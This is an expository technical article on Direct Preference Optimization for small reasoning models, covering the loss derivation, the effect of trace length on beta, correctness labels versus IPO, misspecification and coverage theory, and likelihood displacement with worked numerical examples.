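# Direct Preference Optimization on small reasoning models

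## Preference training, reasoning models and the meaning of "small"

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. It needs no separate model to score answers and no reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues published the method in May 2023. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on training language models, Nathan Lambert recalls that it took people until about that autumn to find data and settings that made it work. During 2024 it became the usual choice for open models. Most advice about DPO dates from that period and comes from work on general chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), where humans or other AI systems judged which answer was better.

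Researchers have since applied DPO to much smaller models and to problems with a single right answer, often with few examples and little hardware. It is less clear whether the older advice holds in these settings. Understanding why it might not requires knowing what DPO acts on and what comes before and after it in training.

### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

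$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer's earlier tokens. In practice people work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

This number depends mostly on length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a log-probability of about −1.05. A thousand-token answer with the same probability per token has a log-probability of about −105, which is a probability near $10^{-46}$. The absolute log-probability is therefore a poor measure of quality. DPO instead uses the difference between an answer's log-probability under the model being trained, called the policy, and its log-probability under a frozen copy, called the reference model.

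### What each stage trains on

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Lecture 1* of the same course, Lambert shows a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A version with further training answers in two sentences and stops. This further training is called post-training, and DPO is one form of it.

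Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers token by token. The loss is the negative log-probability of the given answer $y^\star$, summed over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y^\star|} \log \pi(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers written by a stronger model is called distillation. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) cites several studies in which data written by strong models markedly improved smaller models' mathematical performance. SFT data contains only answers to imitate, with no examples marked as answers to avoid.

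A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. DPO trains on a fixed collection of these pairs, using a loss that falls as the model makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The data are on-policy if the answers come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs prompts and a way to check answers, but no pre-written responses. The model generates new attempts, called rollouts, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft report on a 3.8-billion-parameter model, uses a reward of +1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

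GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common algorithm for this. For each question it samples a group of $G$ rollouts, collects their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and scores each rollout against its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, with rewards of ±1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct rollout scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes rollouts with positive scores more probable and the others less probable. It also caps the size of each step and penalizes drift from a reference model, using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the question contributes only the penalty.

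The order of these stages has changed over the years. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe as the early standard: SFT on about 10,000 examples, then training a reward model on human comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, ran SFT on about a million examples, then a stage on preference pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), which reports on a family of fully open models, keeps that order for its reasoning models, with DPO as the middle stage. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.3 million answers for SFT and 200,000 pairs for DPO.

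DPO is optional, though. The recipe for DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that developers of many later reasoning models copied, alternates SFT and reinforcement learning and has no DPO stage. Several large models of 2026 finish training with another method, which merges a set of specialised models into one. Developers who use DPO nearly always apply it after SFT, so its benefit depends on how much room for improvement the SFT left.

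### Two kinds of preference

Lambert's first lecture includes a typical chat pair, for a prompt that asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". It is not exactly false, but a judge finds the chosen answer more helpful. Another judge who prefers informal answers could disagree. As Lambert points out in the textbook, the chosen answer in such data is often better only relative to the rejected one, and both may be right or both wrong.

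*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many each person gets. A rollout that divides 96 cookies by 16 gets the correct answer, 6. A rollout that counts each batch as one dozen gets 3. The first becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one, without anyone having to judge which reads better. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes preferences as a tool for cases with no right answer, and notes that in narrow domains, automatically built pairs like this one can work better than pairs based on judged quality.

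The automatic label has weaknesses too. It covers only the final answer, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Wang and colleagues cite work on competition problems that found errors in as many as 51.8% of the generated solutions. The answer key can also be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of their problems contain serious errors, but one of the three examples they print contains such an error. In it, people at a party drink 22 of 36 sodas, which leaves 14, but the printed solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11. A checker using that key would label the correct solution as rejected.

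A checker also cannot rank two correct solutions or two incorrect ones, so a question that a model always or never solves yields no preference pair from that model's own rollouts.

### What a reasoning trace adds

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. In early work, Cobbe and colleagues found that fine-tuning a 6-billion-parameter model to output the answer without a trace lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 20.6% to 5.2%. Their traces were a few lines long, but models have written far longer ones since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues distinguish the older traces, which are short and linear, from long traces in which the model tries an approach, finds an inconsistency and backtracks.

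The chosen sentence about the blue sky has about thirty tokens. *SPOT* (2026), a paper on compressing reasoning traces, reports much longer outputs for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with averages ranging from 1,316 tokens on GSM8K to 11,357 on the 2025 edition of AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

The DPO loss compares two sums of log-probabilities. With long reasoning traces, each sum has thousands of terms, but the pair still has only one label. If the first mistake in a rejected trace comes four-fifths of the way through, all the sound steps before it still count as part of the rejected answer. Labeling individual steps would avoid this, but it takes a lot of work. However, because each trace ends in something a program can check, pairs are easy to build for anyone with enough compute to generate the rollouts.

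### The benchmarks

Studies of small reasoning models often use the same test sets, including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME. GSM8K has about 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Of these, 7,500 are for training, and *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives the number for testing as 1,319. MATH-500 is a fixed selection of 500 competition problems from the 5,000 test problems in the larger MATH collection. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 problems a year, split between two exams of 15, and its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

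GPQA Diamond is the only one of the four benchmarks that does not test mathematics. It contains 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and guessing would score 25% on average. According to *SOD* (2026), a paper on distilling small models, experts in the relevant field score about 65%, while skilled people from other fields with full internet access score about 34%.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Value of one question (percentage points) | Average output of a 7B reasoning model in *SPOT* (tokens) |
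|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 | 1,316 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 | 3,775 |
| AIME (one year) | 30 | 3.3 | 10,874 (2024); 11,357 (2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 | 8,238 |

Scores on the small test sets are noisy. For a model that would solve half of such problems in the long run, the choice of 30 problems for AIME alone gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points. For GPQA Diamond, the figure is about 3.6 points. Most papers now average over repeated runs, which reduces the randomness from sampling answers but not the error from the choice of problems. Comparing two models on the same questions helps, though a three-point gain on AIME is still only about one problem. Scores also vary with the exam year. The 7-billion-parameter model in *SPOT* scores 54.3% on AIME 2024 and 36.0% on AIME 2025.

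### Four things that "small-scale" can mean

In DPO experiments, "small-scale" may mean few model parameters, few training examples, limited hardware, or a narrow task. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

No agreed parameter count separates small models from large ones. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) defines "small" only relative to a larger model, while *A Short Survey on Small Reasoning Models* (2025) sets the limit at typically under 10 billion parameters. Here, a small model has up to about 4 billion parameters, and models of 7 to 8 billion serve as the comparison. The 10-billion limit would count results from an 8-billion-parameter model as evidence about small models, but it is uncertain whether such results hold for models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer.

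The number of parameters that training changes is separate from the size of the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, LoRA learns two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the original. At rank 16, the two matrices have 131,072 entries in total, under 1% of the original number. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took the idea to an extreme and brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. That model still has the capacity of all its 8 billion weights, so the result is weak evidence of what a 1-billion-parameter model can do.

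A small model can be trained on a large dataset. Xu and colleagues cite a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reached 83.9% on MATH-500 after distillation on 800,000 examples. They also show that small datasets can affect small and large models differently. Distillation sets of roughly a thousand carefully selected examples had improved larger models, but one such set cut the MATH-500 score of their own 3.8-billion-parameter model from 71.8% to 47.0%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's limited capacity. That is plausible, but the model also had no earlier training on long reasoning traces, and results from one model cannot separate the two explanations.

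The training stages require very different amounts of compute. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a full sweep over learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job. The developers later extended the reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. A team with one machine may well choose DPO because it lacks the compute for RLVR, regardless of which method would produce the better model.

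How narrow an experiment is affects what counts as success. The Olmo 3 developers tested their models on mathematics, coding, instruction following, general knowledge and chat, so they could see if a gain in one area came with a loss in another. An experiment that trains and tests a model on GSM8K alone would miss such a loss, though the loss may not matter for its purpose.

Published studies often vary one of these four things, and readers take the results as evidence about another. If DPO on 5,000 GSM8K pairs adds nothing to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model may lack capacity, the pairs may be too few, the team may have lacked the budget to search over settings, or SFT may already have achieved the gains available on the task. Separating these explanations requires experiments that hold three of the four things fixed, and there are too few of them.

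The Olmo 3 developers worked out their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model, which assumes that findings from smaller models hold for larger ones. Applying DPO advice from large chat models to a small reasoning model assumes the reverse, and also that the advice holds for a different kind of preference. Which findings about DPO hold for a small model with a narrow, checkable task and limited preference pairs and compute?

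## How the DPO loss is derived and what it assumes

DPO starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) rearranges that objective into a loss that needs only four log-probabilities per preference pair. The rearrangement relies on assumptions, some of which fit small models and correctness labels badly.

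### From a penalized reward to a loss on pairs

Suppose a function $r(x,y)$ gives every answer a score, its reward. The aim is a policy whose answers earn high rewards without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward and the second is a penalty for distance. A large β makes distance expensive.

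This problem has an exact solution. Define a distribution that multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ maximizes the objective.

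If a correct answer to a question earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the reference model is right 20% of the time, the optimal policy is right 40% of the time with β = 1 and 99.98% of the time with β = 0.1. If the reference model assigns zero probability to correct answers, the optimal policy does too, at any β.

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless for text. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

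$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ to $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Putting the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the optimum, and taking the negative log-probability of the recorded preferences, gives the DPO loss:

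$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. An answer's log-ratio, $\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, is the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. The two terms of the margin $m$ are the implicit rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that every reward function can be written as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, so this rewriting can omit it without losing generality. The proof allows $\pi$ to be any distribution over answers, but a real network can represent only some of these distributions.

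### The gradient and one worked pair

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A training step follows the negative of this gradient, so it pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The strength of the push depends on the weight $\sigma(-m)$, which is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong order. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0, a weight of 0.5 and a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The weight approaches 1 for pairs with a large negative margin and 0 for pairs with a large positive margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

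Take one pair with β = 0.1:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −42 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −41 | −48 |
| Change | −1 | −6 |
| Implicit reward | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The margin is −0.1 − (−0.6) = 0.5. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.5})$ = 0.474, down from 0.693, and the weight has fallen to 0.38. But the chosen answer is now 2.7 times less likely than before, which is a case of likelihood displacement. The loss still fell because the rejected answer is about 400 times less likely, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability, which is 5.

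The loss can also be low while the policy still favours the rejected answer. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a positive margin only means that the ratio of chosen to rejected probability has risen relative to the reference model. If the reference log-probabilities had been −50 for the chosen answer and −42 for the rejected one, the same margin of 0.5 would leave the rejected answer about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. The chosen answer would become more likely only at a margin above 0.8.

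### Why β changes its meaning on long traces

A small change per token adds up over a long answer. Suppose training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 0.01 per token relative to the rejected one's, a change of about 1% in probability. With two answers of equal length and β = 0.1:

| Tokens per answer | Gap in log-ratio | Margin | Gradient weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.668 |
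| 500 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.474 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 11,000 | 110 | 11 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

At 5,000 tokens, the weight is one seventy-fifth of its starting value, so the pair has almost stopped contributing. A pair of 50-token answers would need a relative shift of 1 per token, a factor of 2.7 in probability, for its weight to fall as far. The length in the last row is close to the average length of the AIME outputs from the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model discussed earlier.

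In the original objective, β limits the change over a whole answer. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy separates correct from wrong answers by 10 in total log-ratio, whatever their length. That averages 0.2 per token over 50 tokens but 0.002 over 5,000. Length matters because the gradient has a term for every token, including connecting words and formatting that differ between the two traces by chance, and not just for the few tokens where the reasoning goes wrong. So β = 0.1, taken from work on chat models, has a different effect on long reasoning traces. For the same shift per token to produce the same margin, a pair of 5,000-token traces needs a β one hundred times smaller than a pair of 50-token answers.

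Unequal trace lengths can also lower the loss without the policy learning which reasoning is correct. Suppose every token in both traces loses 0.01 in log-probability. The total log-probability then falls by 30 for a chosen trace of 3,000 tokens and by 50 for a rejected trace of 5,000. With β = 0.1, the margin becomes 2 and the loss drops to 0.127.

Length normalization divides each log-ratio by the answer's number of tokens:

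$$m_{\text{norm}}=\beta\left(\frac{\Delta(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\Delta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

When log-probabilities are divided by length, a shift of 0.01 per token adds 0.01β to a response's score at any length, so a uniform drift cancels between the two responses. β therefore has to be much larger than in the ordinary loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) describes two ranking methods from about the same time as DPO, RRHF and PRO, that already divide by length.

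The derivation ties an answer's reward to its total log-probability, so the length-normalized loss no longer follows from the KL-penalized objective. Normalization also reduces the influence of decisive tokens. In a 5,000-token answer, changing one token's log-probability by 5 moves the average by only 0.001.

SimPO, which Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced in 2024, normalizes by length and also drops the reference model:

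$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The constant γ is a target that β times the difference between the two averages has to exceed. Suppose both answers in the worked pair have 40 tokens. Their average log-probabilities under the policy are −1.025 and −1.2. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the expression inside σ is 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15 and the loss is 0.771, so the pair still has a weight above one half. Training no longer needs the reference model in memory, which helps on a single GPU, but nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point.

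### Assumptions and what strains them

| Assumption | Role in the derivation | What strains it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can express the optimum | Lets the trained network stand in for $\pi_r$ | A small model, or training only some of its weights |
| The pairs cover the relevant answers | Lets implicit rewards fitted on pairs hold for other answers | A small dataset, and long traces |
| Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with finite odds | Turns differences in reward into probabilities | A correctness label |

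### Correctness labels and IPO

The Bradley-Terry model describes a judge who sometimes picks the worse answer. If the correct answer has a reward of 1 and the wrong answer has a reward of 0, the model predicts that the judge picks the correct answer 73% of the time, whereas an automatic checker picks it every time.

The margin that minimizes the DPO loss is the log-odds of the label. If the chosen answer wins 90% of comparisons, the best margin is 2.2. If it always wins, the best margin is infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In that case, according to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), DPO overfits the preferences and the KL penalty has no effect. Changing β alters how quickly the gradient fades but does not make the best margin finite. In the derivation, β controls how far the policy moves from the reference model,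 but in practice that distance also depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

Datasets of human judgements also usually have one label per pair, so a model that memorizes its training pairs has the same problem. But people disagree about similar pairs, so a model that cannot memorize each label will settle at a finite margin. Correctness labels contain little such disagreement, apart from errors in the answer key.

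Wills and colleagues studied what happens when noisy preferences break the Bradley-Terry model. Because the model gives each answer one score, log-odds must add up. If $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with log-odds of 1, and $y_2$ beats $y_3$ with log-odds of 1, then $y_1$ must beat $y_3$ with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. Real preferences can violate this without forming a cycle: 95% would be a violation. Wills and colleagues bound the resulting excess loss, meaning the loss beyond the lowest that any predictor of pairwise preferences could reach:

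$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{8}A+\tfrac{1}{24}C$$

$A$ is the squared error of the model's best approximation to the part of the preferences that scores can represent. $C$ is the average, over triples of answers, of the squared difference between the log-odds of preferring the first to the third and the sum of the log-odds of preferring the first to the second and the second to the third. A larger model can reduce $A$ but not $C$. Training on a finite number of pairs adds an estimation error, which shrinks with more data but can grow with model size.

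That separates three explanations for a disappointing DPO run: too little capacity, inconsistent preferences and too few pairs. However, the theorem covers only simple feedforward networks that output scores, and it assumes finite log-odds. Correctness labels fall outside it because their log-odds are infinite. They don't cause the inconsistency that $C$ measures, since preferring correct answers to wrong ones never creates a cycle.

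IPO, or identity preference optimization, deals with certain labels directly. Azar and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and its loss for one pair, as given in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Δ is again the log-ratio, and the parameter τ replaces β. The loss is lowest when the gap in log-ratio equals $1/(2\tau)$, and it rises if the gap widens further. For τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The worked pair has a gap of 5, so its IPO loss and gradient are both zero. The 5,000-token pair has a gap of 50 and a loss of 2,025, so training narrows its gap. IPO therefore needs an adjustment for length as well.

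IPO's target of $1/(2\tau)$ can be justified for correctness labels. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes IPO's objective as the probability of beating an answer from a fixed model, minus τ times the KL divergence. If two correct or two wrong answers count as a tie, worth half a win each, a correct answer's chance of winning is exactly one half higher than a wrong one's, however often the fixed model solves the question. Dividing this difference by τ gives the target. IPO therefore has a finite optimum even when the checker is always right.

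A finite target can be too small, though. If the reference log-probabilities are −50 for the chosen answer and −42 for the rejected one, a gap of 5 leaves the rejected answer more likely. Published settings also follow different conventions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses a target of $1/\beta$ for IPO, so a setting of 0.1 means a gap of 10 instead of 5.

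### Policies that cannot express the optimum

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO finds when the policy is limited. They assumed unlimited Bradley-Terry data from a true reward $r^*$ and exact minimization of the loss. Under those conditions, the implicit reward that DPO finds is

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_\beta}\;\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{*}_{x,y,y'}\,\|\,p^{r}_{x,y,y'}\big)$$

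$\mathcal{R}_\beta$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express, $n$ is the number of times two answers are compared in the data, and $p^*$ and $p^r$ are the true and fitted preference probabilities. DPO recovers the optimal policy if $\mathcal{R}_\beta$ contains the true reward $r^*$. Otherwise, it returns the closest fit, with each pair of answers weighted by $n$.

Their counterexample has three answers with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. The reference model gives each answer probability one third. Suppose nearly all pairs compare the first answer with the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ, and the best answer becomes less likely. With β = 10 and only those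 pairs, θ ends at 0.1 and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.968. If most pairs had compared the first answer with the second, DPO would have lowered θ and made the best answer more likely.

This failure requires a true reward that the policy cannot represent and a dataset in which some pairs are compared more often than others. It can occur even with ample data and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The proof assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. When the reward is either 0 or 1, no answer has an intermediate reward, so training cannot promote a middling answer by mistake. But the loss also sums over prompts, so questions with more pairs carry more weight, and a model with little capacity could trade accuracy on some questions for accuracy on others.

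It is unclear how much this harms a real model of 1 billion parameters. Every language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so all of them are limited in the formal sense, and the theorem does not quantify the effect of size. Gopalan and colleagues tested a corrected loss, AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset for each answer to absorb what the policy cannot express. They measured how often a model ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one, which is easier than writing a correct answer. When they trained and tested on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, AuxDPO improved this rate by 6.1 points more than DPO did for an 8-billion-parameter model, 6.3 for a 1-billion one and 8.7 for a 0.6-billion one. On a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, the differences were 10.7, 9.2 and 10.2 points. AuxDPO did better than DPO in every case, but its advantage did not clearly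 grow as models shrank.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared DPO with the two-stage method, which first fits a reward model and then optimizes the policy against it. With unlimited data and exact optimization, the ranking depends on which of the two models is too weak:

| | Policy class contains the optimum | Policy class does not |
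|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Equal | Two-stage at least as good, sometimes strictly better |
| **Reward class does not** | DPO at least as good, sometimes strictly better | Either can win; equal if both classes express the same rewards |

A small model with a reliable checker belongs in the top right cell, because the checker supplies the true reward and the policy is the weak part. Shi and colleagues proved that sampling new pairs from the current policy does not always close the gap in this case. This favors RLVR, although a real RLVR run on limited compute falls far short of exact optimization.

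They checked these predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using preferences about safety. The two-stage method beat DPO when the reward model was perfect and the first half of the policy was frozen, but DPO did better when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was weak. Freezing layers restricts what training can change, which is closer to using LoRA than to using a smaller model.

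Their account of limited data bears more directly on reasoning. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas a DPO policy has to assign a probability to each token, and the optimal probability depends on the rewards of every possible completion. With a 0-or-1 reward, the policy has to reflect, at every token, how likely the reference model is to finish correctly from there. That likelihood can be a complicated function of the text so far, even when the reward is simple.

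Shi and colleagues made this precise for two-token answers, with a reward that depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. From $n$ pairs, a suitable reward model reaches an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is well above $d^2$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the second bound is about 14 times the first, ignoring constants. The proof does not extend to three or more tokens. On GPT-2-large with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank. The difference is larger in practice for tasks with a checker, because the reward does not have to be learned.

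### Answers missing from the pairs

DPO evaluates the policy only on answers in the dataset. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that if a policy minimizes the loss, one can reduce the probabilities of all the paired answers to a prompt by a common factor and move the removed probability to any other answers without changing the loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether those other answers are correct. In a network, the same weights determine the probabilities of both the paired answers and the others, so where the probability goes depends on how the network generalizes.

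Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, identified the coverage that DPO needs for a guarantee. For every policy in the class, every prompt and every answer, the ratio of probabilities must stay below a constant:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

If this holds, and the implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most ε on answers from the reference model, DPO falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If it fails, a policy can fit the reward well on answers from the reference model and still put probability on an answer that model never gives, which makes the KL penalty infinite. IPO has the same weakness. Reinforcement learning with a bounded reward needs the ratio to stay bounded only for policies near the reference model, because it samples answers from the current policy and penalizes drift from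 the reference model on those answers.

For long reasoning traces, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. A thousand-token trace can easily have a reference probability of $10^{-46}$, and if the class contains a policy that always generates this trace, $C$ is at least $10^{46}$. No realistic ε compensates for a $C$ that large. The theorem explains why preference pairs alone do not guarantee good behaviour on unseen traces, but it cannot explain a difference between model sizes, because the same problem applies to large models.

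Gopalan and colleagues stress that DPO fails in their counterexample even though the coverage condition holds with $C=3$. The two results are compatible because the guarantee also requires a small ε, and a policy with one parameter cannot fit all three rewards. A small model can violate both the coverage condition and the small-ε condition.

Missing answers are not always harmful. Song and colleagues give an example with shared features in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers in the data and correctly raises that of a better answer the data lack. Their proposed remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained to summarize forum posts, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from the reference model from 44.9 to 27.1. The samples need no labels, but the policy has to generate them throughout training, which brings back some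 of the computation that DPO was meant to avoid.

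## Why the preferred answer can become less likely

In the worked pair above, the chosen answer became 2.7 times less likely while the DPO loss fell. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and listed six earlier papers that had observed it.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so whatever the chosen and rejected answers lose goes to other answers. Suppose a question has three possible answers. The chosen one starts with a probability of 0.60, the rejected one with 0.30 and the third with 0.10. After training, the probabilities are 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78. The chosen answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one instead of twice as likely, so with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616. The loss doesn't include the third answer, even though the model now gives it most of the time.

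Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics because few answers are correct. That holds for final answers but less clearly for reasoning traces. Accuracy is the total probability of all traces that end in the right answer, which can be worded in a vast number of ways. A single trace with a probability of $10^{-46}$ adds nothing measurable to that total, whether it becomes more likely or less. A falling log-probability for the chosen traces is a warning sign, but the model's output can still improve.

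### One prompt and one-token answers

Earlier explanations included limited model capacity, the number of examples or tokens, and the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues ran an experiment that removed most of these factors. They trained each model with one epoch of SFT, then ran DPO on a single prompt, with one token as the chosen answer and another as the rejected one. The prompts were statements that the model had to agree or disagree with. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

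| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
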